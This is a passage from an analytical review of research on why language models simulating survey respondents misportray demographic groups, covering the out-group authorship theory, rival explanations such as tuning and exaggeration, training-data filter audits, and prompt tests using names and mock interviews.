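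Different models also err in different ways. Ratto found that they sometimes misrepresented the same group differently on the same question. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 answered the January survey on behalf of the same 6,700 people. Their average errors were similar, at 11.4 and 13.3 points, but they did well on almost entirely different questions. For example, 100% of GPT-5.1's answers expressed dissatisfaction with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of Opus 4.6's and 69% of real Americans'. If models repeated a common outsider's view of each group, they should make much the same mistakes. They could have absorbed different outsiders' views, but that explanation doesn't predict which mistakes a given model will make.

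The size of the errors is no better guide, because it doesn't consistently track disadvantage. Ratto's results suggest that models do worst for disadvantaged groups, and Pew's figures for Black adults and people without a college education fit that pattern. But Republicans, who are hardly a marginalised group, had the largest average error in Pew's table. The simulation was much worse for Republicans than for Democrats in January and April, when many questions concerned President Trump and his policies, but equally bad for both parties in March, when the questions were about world affairs and the Constitution.

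Wang and colleagues, who ran the original three-way comparison, proposed that misportrayal affects groups that outsiders remark on more than members do, and didn't expect it to depend on marginalisation alone. Republicans could be such a group if much of the writing about them comes from their opponents. A large error for Republicans is compatible with this idea but barely tests it, because the size of the error doesn't show whether the model's answers lean toward outsiders' portrayals of Republicans.

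A model can also do badly on disadvantaged groups because it makes everyone too confident and too well informed. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that real people chose "not sure" 16% of the time on opinion questions that offered it, while simulated people chose it only 4% of the time. Asked what the First Amendment guarantees, 98% of simulated people correctly picked freedom of the press, compared with 52% of real adults. If people with less schooling are more often unsure or mistaken, the model's answers will be further from theirs than from other people's, even if it doesn't stereotype them.

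Pollsters could find out which of a model's errors are in the same direction as outsiders' errors by asking some of their panel an extra question. For example, Pew could ask a sample of Democrats what percentage of Republicans have a favourable view of Israel. The real figure is 58% and the simulated one is 95%. If Democrats guessed 90%, r, the model's error divided by theirs, would be 37/32, or about 1.2, and the simulation would be close to their picture of Republicans. If they guessed 65%, r would be 37/7, or about 5.3, and the simulation would exaggerate far more than they do. If they guessed 50%, r would be negative, because the model and the Democrats would have erred in opposite directions. Republicans would have to guess as well, because they might hold the same mistaken picture of their own party.

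## Why training text would favour the outsider's account

Even if a model's errors matched outsiders' guesses exactly, the match wouldn't show how the outsiders' view got into the model. Wang and colleagues think it came from the training text. Their argument has four steps:

1. Web text rarely has author linkage, meaning information that ties a passage to the identity of the person who wrote it.
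2. A group's label, such as "the Asian person", therefore appears mostly in text about the group, and is missing from most of what its members write.
3. Outsiders write much of the text about a group.
4. A model trained to predict text learns what tends to accompany the label, so a prompt containing the label makes the model produce what outsiders write.

If a blind woman posts recipes for ten years and never mentions her sight, her posts don't affect what a model associates with the word "blind", but one article about blindness by a sighted columnist does.

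*Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), a workshop version of the paper, mentions two exceptions to the first step: authors' names, which can suggest race or gender, and autobiographical writing. Style is a third exception. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six leading models guess an author's age, cites several earlier studies in which models inferred personal attributes from unlabelled text. A model may therefore learn how teenagers write even where nobody states their age. These inferences can be stereotyped too, since the six models misjudged authors' ages on a test that broke the usual link between formal writing and older writers.

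If the problem arises because training text isn't linked to its author's identity, models should do worst with identities that names don't reveal. Wang and colleagues included age and disability partly for that reason. Their results for non-binary people and people with impaired vision fit the prediction, but those for Millennials, Baby Boomers and people with ADD or ADHD do not, and White people have the highest count on the question about life in America.

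The third step is closer to a guess. The full paper says that text about a group is "just as likely, if not more likely" to come from outsiders. The workshop version says only that its authors "could imagine" outsiders writing most of it. Its one documented example is autism, which doctors and other outsiders have mostly described in medical terms. Whether outsiders write half of the text or most of it matters a good deal.

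Wang and colleagues have also become more careful about the conclusion. The workshop version called models "doomed" to misportray groups, while the full paper calls this likely and makes no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on a new dataset that links each text to its author's identity. Some later papers are less careful. The introduction to *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) gives online text as the source of outsiders' stereotypes, but the paper's experiment doesn't test where they come from.

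### A mixture of two kinds of text

The argument is easier to check as a formula:

text given the label = share by members × members' text + share by outsiders × outsiders' text.

"Text" here means a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible passage. The formula is true of any collection of writing, because either a member or an outsider wrote each passage. A claim about the size of the shares could be false, and so could the assumption that a prompted model reproduces this mixture.

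In the invented hardship ratings from earlier, members average 3.0 and outsiders imitating them average 3.5. If outsiders wrote 80% of the labelled text, a model that reproduced the mixture would average 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.4. Its position between the two groups, r, would be 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For averages like these, r always equals the outsiders' share. If outsiders wrote exactly half the text, the model would be equally far from both groups, so "just as likely" isn't enough to produce out-group misportrayal, which requires outsiders to write more than half.

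A mixture also can't fall outside the range of what is mixed, so r can't exceed 1. But the models that Wang and colleagues tested rated life for racial groups as harder than outsiders did, and GPT-4o's Democratic persona expressed greener views than real Democrats hold or Republicans attribute to them. A mixture can't produce either result if the outsiders in these studies are like the outsiders who write on the web.

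Survey participants may not be a good stand-in for the outsiders who wrote the training text. A participant who has to imagine a blind person's opinion of immigration thinks about it for a few minutes. A journalist mentions that somebody is blind when blindness is part of the story, so published text about blind people may dwell on blindness far more than the participant does. A model that reproduces web text faithfully could therefore emphasise blindness more than the participants do. This defence of the theory is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because survey answers would no longer show what outsiders contributed to the training text.

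A mixture of members' and outsiders' text also doesn't easily explain why models' answers vary less than members' do. If the two groups' ratings are equally spread out around different averages, the mixture is slightly more spread out than either. It can be less varied than the members' ratings only if outsiders' text is more uniform. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the models' flat answers to cross-entropy, which they argue rewards a model for producing the likelier text, but this is doubtful as a general account. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes and 40% no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.98. Cross-entropy therefore penalises flattening, and a perfectly trained model would keep the 60–40 split. The flatness must have another source, such as later tuning or the limits of a small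 model.

### A prompt contains more than a label

An identity prompt tells a model to speak as a member of the group, and members are much more likely than outsiders to write about the group in the first person. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how far this could change the mixture.

| Passages in the training text | By members | By outsiders | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the group's label | 200 | 800 | 20% |
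| Containing the label and written in the first person | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Also following an instruction to play a role | 2 | 18 | 10% |

Of 1,000 labelled passages, members wrote 200 and outsiders 800. If 60% of the members' passages and 5% of the outsiders' are in the first person, members wrote 120 first-person passages and outsiders wrote 40. Members therefore wrote three quarters of the first-person passages, though only a fifth of all the labelled passages. A model that drew on these 160 first-person passages would average 3.125 for hardship, much closer to the members' 3.0 than to the outsiders' 3.5.

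The reversal depends on how rarely outsiders write as "I". Outsiders outnumber members four to one here, so members must use the first person more than four times as often to write most of the first-person passages. They use it twelve times as often, in 60% of their passages compared with 5% of outsiders'. If outsiders used it in 15% of theirs, each group would contribute 120 first-person passages.

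So Wang and colleagues' argument needs another premise to work in this example, most naturally that an identity prompt resembles the kinds of text in which outsiders speak as members. A blind man who describes his commute on a forum has no reason to begin with "Speak from the perspective of a person with impaired vision." Instructions like that usually come before fiction, classroom exercises, role-playing games and the example replies that developers use for tuning, and the people who write these often don't belong to the group. In the last row of the table, 2 of the members' first-person passages and 18 of the outsiders' follow such an instruction, so outsiders wrote 90% of the text most like the prompt.

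Wang and colleagues don't state this premise. It is plausible and would also explain why a model might do better with a prompt that looks like the start of a real person's interview. But it changes the theory, which would then depend on who writes role-play rather than on who writes about blind people in general.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to whether the speaker belongs to the group, as well as to the group's label. In Oldenhof and colleagues' word-pairing task, the results for models given no perspective fell between those for models speaking as Straattaal users and those for models speaking as non-users. Models would produce this ordering if they had learned from a mixture of text by users and non-users, and each instruction selected one part of it. However, a model could produce the same ordering if it had learned about users' pride in Straattaal only from newspaper articles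 by non-users.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) uses prompts that separate the two influences more cleanly. They cover 16 kinds of identity, including religious, occupational and geopolitical ones. The basic version tells the model to consider itself a member of a group and continues with "we" or "us". One variant replaces the identity with the meaningless "abc", and another keeps the identity but refers to the group as "them". If the mixture account is right, switching from "us" to "them" should move a model's text away from members' descriptions of the group and towards outsiders'. To check this, researchers would need descriptions written by both members and outsiders.

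### Groups that others name more often than members do

The outsiders' share presumably differs between groups, which would explain why Wang and colleagues expect misportrayal mainly for groups that outsiders remark on more than members do. Their hypothesis draws on markedness, originally an idea about grammar. Cheng and colleagues explain that an English plural is marked because it has an ending, usually "-s", while the singular has none. Linguists and anthropologists later extended the idea to social categories.

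The outsiders' share of the labelled text about a group can be large either because the group's members write little of it or because outsiders write a great deal. White Americans seldom mention their own race, since they tend to see it as the norm, so people of other races may supply much of the text that calls somebody White. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision may mention their identity often, but they are small groups that many other people discuss.

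This hypothesis explains the study's oddest result, the very high count for White people, which a theory about marginalised groups can't. But Wang and colleagues may well have thought of it after seeing that result. The workshop version reports the same main groups and makes the same general argument about training text, but it doesn't mention markedness or explain the count for White people. The full paper introduces the hypothesis directly after the counts. This doesn't prove that the hypothesis came after the result, because the workshop version is very short and refers readers to a longer draft. The autism example also shows that they had considered one of the two routes without relying on their own results, since autism wasn't among the 16 identities, but there is no similar evidence for the route that applies to White people.

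Some of the original results count against the hypothesis. Men and people without disabilities are also unmarked, so their results should resemble White people's if members' silence is what matters. Neither group's results leaned towards outsiders in a majority of comparisons. Nor did those for White men or White women, although the workshop version mentions a weaker effect for White men on the question about life in America. The hypothesis could still be right if members and outsiders gave answers for these groups that were too similar for any lean to be detected. But it wouldn't explain why White people's count drops on the political questions, because the label is the same. Perhaps people of other races write about being White in America but rarely about White people's views on healthcare.

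Independent evidence supports part of this explanation for White people. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) examines CLIP, a model that compares pictures and captions by representing both as lists of numbers. The study tests whether CLIP places each photograph of a White face closer to "a photo of a person" or to "a photo of a white person". A high percentage were closer to the neutral caption, while photographs of Black and Asian faces tended to be closer to the caption that named the race. (The study calls a high percentage "high markedness", the reverse of the usual meaning.) This suggests that caption writers leave White people's race unmentioned. The hypothesis also depends on who the writers are when they do mention it, which the study doesn't show.

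A proper test would start with identities outside the original 16. Right-handed and heterosexual people are unmarked, refugees are a small group that others discuss constantly, and vegans write a great deal about being vegan. Researchers could sample training text to estimate how much of the writing that names each group comes from outsiders, then publish the predicted ranking before questioning members, outsiders and models. They would also have to confirm that members and outsiders answer differently. If right-handed people and refugees ranked near the top for how closely models echo outsiders, and vegans near the bottom, the hypothesis would have predicted a result nobody had seen.

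### Three other explanations

A model could sound like an outsider without having learned its portrayal of a group from outsiders. The main alternative explanations are preference tuning, a general tendency to exaggerate, and a prompt that suggests identity should matter, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | How far the model errs | Which identities it affects | Before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
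| Outsiders' text | As far as outsiders' text does, and no further | Those that outsiders name most often relative to members | Already present |
| Preference tuning | Towards whatever the raters liked, whether or not outsiders believe it | Mainly those on which raters want care | Absent or much weaker |
| Exaggeration | Beyond the members, away from the general population, even where outsiders understate the difference | Any that differ from the population | Could be present |
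| A prompt that signals relevance | The identity becomes a topic, whatever the question | Any that the prompt mentions, including trivial ones | Could be present |

Preference tuning is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can compare a model before and after it. Wang and colleagues partly tested this with Wizard Vicuna, the model tuned without moralising replies. It still leaned towards outsiders when it spoke as a White person. It also made every group sound more liberal than its members did, by a wider margin than the other three models, which counts against the theory that tuning for good behaviour makes models liberal. But Wizard Vicuna was still tuned on example replies, and these may have contained an outsider's tone that the filter for moralising didn't catch.

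Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared seven pairs of small open models before and after tuning, using 57 personal attributes such as gender and tolerance of risk. For each attribute, they changed one value in the prompt and measured how far the model's preference shifted between two possible answers. After tuning, the average shift was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the pair. A model's answers can therefore differ much more between groups after tuning without training on any new text by outsiders about those groups.

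For three of the models, the researchers could separate two stages of tuning, first on example replies and then on pairs of replies in which one is preferred. They tried to predict each stage's effect by multiplying all the shifts by the same number. Compared with predicting no change, this left 63% to 97% of the error for the example-reply stage, but only 22% to 31% for the preference stage. Preference tuning mostly rescaled the influence of every attribute together, while the example replies changed which attributes mattered. In OLMo-3, the example replies strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

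At least in these models, distinctive portrayals are therefore more likely to come from the people who write example replies than from those who rank replies. This also fits the extra premise about role-play and instructions. But Zhou and colleagues tested forced choices rather than paragraphs, and they didn't measure what outsiders expect.

Exaggeration is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it can produce the same answers an outsider would give. Suppose the average for hardship is 2.5 among the general population, 3.0 among members and 3.5 among outsiders. A model that had read only members' writing, but doubled their difference from the population, would answer 3.5, so r would be 1 even though outsiders contributed nothing.

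Exaggeration doesn't explain every result. GPT-4 overstated hardship for White men and White women by more than it did for Black men and Black women. White Americans presumably report less hardship than Black Americans, so a model that exaggerated the difference should have made White people's lives sound even easier. One possible reason is that GPT-4 tends to mention both challenges and opportunities whoever it speaks as. GPT-3.5 rated the answers using samples, and the sample for a 3 mentioned both, while the sample for a 1 said that life was easy because of privilege. A balanced answer would therefore overstate hardship most for people who see little of it in their own lives.

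Exaggeration also doesn't fully explain the errors Zhou and colleagues found when they compared models with human surveys. The tuned version of a model reacted more strongly to personas than the untuned version and sometimes matched people less well. Adjusting the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, closed most of that gap, but the model still put groups in the wrong order. Stretching every difference by the same factor can't change the order, so the models also got something else about the groups wrong.

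The remaining rival explanation is that the model treats the stated identity as relevant to the question, since people seldom mention things for no reason. If a prompt says the speaker has impaired vision and then asks about immigration, a reader could reasonably assume the answer should involve eyesight. GPT-4's remarks about being unable to see crowds at the border would then be a response to an odd request, and need not reflect what sighted people write. Lutz and colleagues note that race and gender are only one aspect of a person, and count it as a fault when self-descriptions differ between groups on that basis alone. But a prompt that gives only a race and a gender leaves the model with little else to write about.

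The best evidence for this rival explanation comes from another part of the original study, in which Wang and colleagues gave the models short invented personas, with facts such as having a cat named George and liking chicken and rice. The models often worked these details into answers on unrelated subjects. The web contains no body of writing by outsiders about owners of cats named George, so the models must have a general tendency to use whatever the prompt mentions. The same tendency could account for much of the talk about eyesight.

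The prompt can't account for what the model says about eyesight once the model has raised the subject. A blind person told to bring up their vision would probably not say that they can't read statistics. Reminding the models that an identity is only one part of a person also barely changed their answers in the one case Wang and colleagues checked. A stronger test would be to give people the identity prompt. If blind participants told to speak from the perspective of a person with impaired vision also brought up eyesight when discussing immigration, the prompt would largely explain why the models do.

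### What changes inside a model when it adopts a viewpoint

Researchers can also look for these causes in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. Two studies from 2026 differ greatly on how much an identity prompt changes this activity.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) distinguishes whether a model represents a group's identity accurately from whether it uses that representation to answer. Replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt with another hardly changed the model's predicted opinions. For two of the three types of identity tested this way, the prediction for a group was no more likely to be closer to that group's real answers than to another group's. If the label has almost no effect, the model isn't drawing on members' text or on outsiders' text. However, the study measured the probabilities of answer letters, and a label might affect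 a written paragraph much more, even if the opinion stays the same. For example, a model speaking as a visually impaired person could discuss its eyesight at length and still recommend the same immigration policy as it would for anyone else.

Political labels have a much larger effect. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told eight tuned models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and recorded how each model represented more than 9,000 common words. They also built 33 scales from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (correlation r = 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = 0.75), and with the conservative persona, words closer to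 "conservative" were (r = 0.79).

Kozlowski and colleagues then compared these changes with real partisan writing. They trained simple word models on about 69 million tokens from each side's news sites, podcasts and campaign emails, and calculated how the relations between the 33 scales differed between the two sides. Across the eight language models, the differences between a model's two personas had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the two bodies of text. The personas therefore resemble what each side writes, at least in broad outline.

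This is evidence against the simplest form of the outsider account. Text by liberals about conservatives would presumably connect "conservative" with "bad", but the conservative persona does the reverse. Politics may be an unusually favourable case, because a news site or a campaign email often reveals its author's side, so a model can link the text to the group that wrote it, which it can't do for blind people. The correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so a persona that doubled them all would get the same score. The models resembled each other more (0.84) than they resembled the partisan texts, perhaps because they share a caricature or just because the simple word models are noisy.

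The study doesn't rule out that the personas come from outsiders' imitations either. A liberal novelist who writes a conservative character will also have him call conservatives good, strong and wise. To test this, Kozlowski and colleagues would need a third body of text, in which liberals write as conservatives and conservatives write as liberals. They would then have to check whether the personas resemble that text more than they resemble what each side writes in its own voice.

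## Who writes the text that models learn from

Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on what share of the training passages that name each group was written by its members. Researchers have mostly counted easier things, such as the dialects in a collection of web pages, the kinds of website it includes and the people it mentions.

### What a word list removes

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a public collection of 365 million English web pages, which Google used to train a model called T5. Its creators ran an April 2019 snapshot of the web through several filters. One deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

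Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that was made without the word list and had 30 million more pages. They estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity.

| Most likely dialect | Pages the word list removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
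| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The differences are large, but the program often misclassifies web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English, all with a background in linguistics, judge 1,054 texts that the same program had picked out of C4. Even where the program assigned a probability of at least 90%, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So some of the pages behind the 42% figure were probably spam, which may contain more forbidden words than ordinary writing. The word list probably did remove a large share of the writing in the dialect, though. A separate program that looks for grammatical features, such as "He be driving", found every one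 of them less often in the filtered version.

Dodge and colleagues also found that the word list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. They read a sample of pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged that only 22% and 36% respectively were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of the deleted pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

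The same list is still in use as a benchmark. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran it and three other filters on web pages from 2024. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they can't show how likely a sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. They also group sentences by the people mentioned, who may not have written them.

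### What quality filters keep

Later developers have used other methods. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a review of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) report that the RefinedWeb collection blocks websites by address, while the Dolma collection uses a program that detects toxic language. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a collection that checks pages against a list of about 3.7 million addresses of adult sites. The list includes several social networks because their users may post adult material, so deleting every page on it would also remove those users' ordinary posts.

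For many leading models, outsiders can't find out which method the developers used. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of one in the reports on GPT-4, Claude or DeepSeek-V3. The audits of public collections therefore apply only by analogy to GPT-4, which was one of the four models in the original three-way comparison.

Many developers also use quality filters, which typically score a page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia. These filters remove far more than word lists do. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A quality filter based on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of the mentions of Western men.

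*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "About me" and "About us" pages of websites to learn about the people behind them. The researchers collected these pages from 10.3 million websites, picked another page at random from each site, and tested ten filters on the random pages. For most of the filters, they checked whose pages scored in the top 10% and whose scored in the bottom 10%.

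One filter used the same method as GPT-3's, comparing pages with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. It ranked 27% of pages from news and media sites in the top 10%, and 16% of pages from a cluster of blog-like sites in the bottom 10%. This fits the outsider account, since journalists mostly write about other people and bloggers often write about themselves.

However, filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals', the reverse of what Lucy and colleagues had expected. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because many organisations are shops with short, repetitive pages. Filters also differed in how they ranked pages by similar people. A filter based on Wikipedia put 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" in the bottom 10%, while a filter meant to detect English put 29% of pages by people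 who called themselves "mummy" in the top 10%. Lucy and colleagues didn't examine race or gender, which people state less often on these pages.

Newer filters, like the old word list, tend to disfavor African American English. Deas and colleagues tested 16, and 13 scored texts in the dialect lower than texts in mainstream White English. About 0.0009% of pages in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, are in the dialect, compared with 0.03% in the broader FineWeb collection. These counts come from the same unreliable program, and an educational filter would also remove lists of search terms.

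A quality filter works largely by changing the mix of topics and formats in the training data. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages by topic and format, then copied the proportions that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces without applying the filter. Models trained on that mix got up to 84% of the filter's benefit. If a group's members write different shares of the news, reference pages and personal writing about the group, a change in the mix will also change how much of the text about the group comes from its members.

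### How a filter could raise the outsiders' share

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages that name gay men, 500 by gay men and 500 by other people. A filter could raise the outsiders' share by removing more passages by gay men than by other people.

1. Some gay men use reclaimed slurs or write frankly about sex, and the word list deletes their pages. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier findings that automatic detectors misjudge reclaimed slurs and do worst on text by the communities they are meant to protect.
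2. News reports and encyclopedia entries about gay men mostly avoid such words, and they resemble the reference text that quality filters look for, so more of them survive.
3. If the filters delete 42% of members' passages and 6.2% of outsiders', 290 passages by gay men and 469 by other people remain. The outsiders' share has risen from 50% to 62%.

The two deletion rates, used here for illustration, are those Dodge and colleagues found for African American and White-aligned English. At those rates, the ratio of outsiders' passages to members' passages always grows by a factor of 0.938/0.58, or 1.62. Outsiders would end up with a majority only if they had originally written at least 38% of the passages, so filtering this uneven could make members a minority if their majority was small, but not if it was large.

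The dialect figures may also have little to do with passages that name a group, because a page written in African American English doesn't have to mention race.

A filter can also lower the outsiders' share. People who aren't lesbians probably wrote much of the sexual and offensive text that mentions lesbians, and the word list deletes that too. Without knowing who wrote the deleted pages, we can't tell whether the list moved the portrayal of lesbians towards outsiders' views or away from them.

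In the original comparison, Black people are not among the identities for which models most often sound like outsiders, even though the word list removes a lot of text in African American English. The comparison therefore gives no sign that filtering matters much, although GPT-4's developers may have used quite different filters.

### The missing number

None of these studies measures what share of the passages that name a group were written by its members, and there seems to be no published figure for any pretraining collection. Dodge and colleagues consider it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine the identity of a document's author.

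The closest figure comes from Deas and colleagues, whose recruited readers judged 51% of C4 texts with features of African American English unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of that 51%, the readers thought 70% weren't written by a person. So of every 100 texts, about 49 seemed to be by native speakers, 36 by machines and 15 by other people, such as a company's social media staff writing "Ball out by clicking the link below". By these judgments, native speakers wrote about three quarters of the human-written texts. Their share could be higher, because readers in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written texts to be unnatural or machine-made.

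This figure is for text in the dialect, but the explanation depends on who writes text that contains the group's label. Someone who writes "He be driving" is much more likely to speak African American English than someone who writes "Black people" is to be Black. Black people could therefore have written far less than three quarters of the passages that contain the label.

Books are easier to attribute because they carry their authors' names. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) classified the writers in a book collection that overlaps heavily with Books3, a set of about 200,000 books used to train language models. White, male, heterosexual and Christian writers predominate, but White writers may still have written only a small part of the passages that call somebody White.

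Forums and social media offer a way to get the missing number. *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (2021) extracts the phrases people use to identify themselves in their profiles. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) uses the short tags that Reddit users attach to their names, and warns that users can lie in them. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) already separates insiders from outsiders in a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their disputes. It records whether a commenter shares the poster's gender and age.

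Researchers could combine these methods with an open training collection. They would find every forum passage that names blind people, trace each one to its author's account, and look for a statement that the author is blind. Some blind authors won't have said so, and the estimate of how much outsiders wrote would depend on how many passages those authors wrote. Suppose 150 of 1,000 passages come from accounts that say the author is blind. If those are half of the passages by blind people, blind people wrote 300 passages and outsiders wrote 70% of the total. If they are only a quarter, blind people wrote 600 and outsiders wrote 40%. The researchers would have to survey a sample of authors to estimate this fraction.

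For some identities, the data that Lucy and colleagues released may already be enough for a first attempt. It includes many people who call themselves atheists or Catholics, with a page of text from each of their websites. Researchers could count the pages that mention atheists and how many of them were written by self-described atheists. But organisations run three quarters of the websites, and it isn't obvious whether a page by an atheist society should count as members' text.

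### Who writes the tuning examples

The people who write example replies for tuning may matter more than their small amount of text suggests, because their role-play examples are more like an identity prompt than most web text is.

For small groups, outsiders probably write nearly all of these examples. If a developer assigns role-play tasks to its writers at random and a group makes up 2% of those writers, outsiders would write about 98% of the group's examples. For women, the outsiders' share might be about half, and for White people it would depend on where the developer hires. This could help explain the results for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but it would explain the result for White people only if most of the writers weren't White.

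Outsiders who rank a model's replies may also be worse at recognising a faithful portrayal of a group. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) asked people to identify the emotions in other people's posts, then compared their answers with the writers' own. Readers from the writer's group did significantly better than outsiders. The study didn't involve ranking a model's replies, so it is only indirect evidence that raters might reward an outsider's version of a group.

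Developers also tune models on replies that other models wrote. If an older model sounds like an outsider when it speaks as a blind person, a newer model trained on its replies can learn the same portrayal. Machine-written text also gets into web collections, as the readers' judgements of C4 suggest. Group members' share of the text about their group could therefore fall even if outsiders wrote no more than before. A count based on C4 would miss most of this change, because C4's pages date from 2019 or earlier.

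## Changing the prompt or the training data as a test of the cause

Researchers can test whether the authorship of the training text matters without knowing who wrote it. If a group's label makes a model draw on outsiders' writing, adding a cue that usually accompanies members' own writing should move the model's answers towards members' answers, and so should further training on text by members. But most researchers who have tried such changes wanted to improve simulations, and few of them collected answers from outsiders. An improvement is evidence for this explanation only if rival explanations don't also predict it.

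### Names instead of labels

An author's name is one of the few clues to identity that often appear in web text. Someone named Darnell Pierre may never mention in an article that he is a Black man, but a model can learn what people with such names write. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated part of their three-way comparison with names in place of identity labels. They chose first names and surnames distinctive of each group in US census data and avoided those of famous people.

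| Group | Names in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Black women | Ebony Washington, Imani Pierre |
| Black men | Darnell Pierre, DeShawn Washington |
| White women | Emily Miller, Molly Cook |
| White men | Connor Miller, Jake Cook |

For Black men and women, names often brought the models' answers closer to those of group members than labels did, both on life in America and on the political questions. Llama-2 speaking as a Black man was among the exceptions, and names didn't remove the problem entirely. Names helped less for White men and women.

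The weak result for White names does not fit the explanation well. If the label "White" mostly makes a model draw on what other people write about White people, a name like Connor Miller should help a great deal, because it should make the model draw on the writing of White men who never mention race. There was also room for improvement, since GPT-4 speaking as a White man had leaned towards outsiders on the researchers' original nearest-neighbour measure. Perhaps a name like "Emily Miller" hardly signals race to a model, so the model writes as an American woman of no particular race.

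The better result for Black names has at least two possible explanations. First, unlike "You are Darnell Pierre", the prompt "Speak from the perspective of a Black man" suggests that race should affect the answer. If Black men seldom mention race when they discuss healthcare but outsiders imitating them often do, any prompt that makes the model talk less about race will bring its answers closer to those of Black men, regardless of who wrote the training text. Second, a name is a weaker cue than a label, so a model that exaggerates group differences would exaggerate them less when given a name.

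Names also carry information about age, class and region. A man called DeShawn is more likely to be 35 than 75, and 49 of the 100 Black men in the study were under 35, so the name may have helped by suggesting the right age. Pierre is a common surname among Haitian families. With only two names per group, it is hard to tell which of these associations changed the answers.

The name prompt also differed in wording, telling the model to "speak exactly like" the person and dropping the phrase "living in America". This is probably a minor problem, because a label prompt with the same "speak exactly like" instruction made little difference for most of the models in Wang and colleagues' check on wording. The question about life in America may be a bigger problem, because it names the group. Unless the researchers changed that question, the model still received the label.

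The largest limitation is that the test could include only groups that names can signal. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody can infer from a name that its owner is non-binary or has impaired vision. Those were the two identities for which models most consistently sounded like outsiders. The models' portrayals had not leaned towards outsiders in a majority of comparisons for any of the four groups in the name test, so the names improved portrayals that were not among the worst.

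A sharper test would use the same name in both prompts but change whether it belongs to the author or the subject of the text. One prompt could begin with a headline and "By Darnell Pierre", and another with a news report about a man called Darnell Pierre. Both suggest the same race, age, class and region, but only the byline makes him the author. If the name helps because it identifies the author, the byline should bring the model's text closer to what group members write, and the news report shouldn't.

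### The same label in a different format

Lutz and colleagues tested names, each a title and a surname, on newer models and also varied how the prompt assigned the role. They used five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender, and answered survey questions as members of eight.

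Lutz and colleagues measured stereotyping by counting each group's distinctive words, as Cheng and colleagues had done. Prompts that used names and the mock-interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. Fewer Black personas talked about resilience and strength, and fewer personas of other non-White groups talked about heritage and culture. The self-descriptions were also generally more varied, except in two of the larger models.

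The prompt's format sometimes made a very large difference. OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt was of the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", but none when a mock interview stated the same race and gender.

The interview result is better evidence about the cause than the name result. An interview in which the respondent states her race uses the same label as a direct instruction and devotes a separate question to it, yet it produced fewer stereotypes. It should have produced just as many if the label alone called up outsiders' text, and more if the problem were that the prompt draws attention to race. The result fits better with the amended explanation, in which a model's answer depends on who usually writes the kind of document the prompt resembles. People who state their race in an interview nearly always belong to the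 group, whereas people who write role-play often don't.

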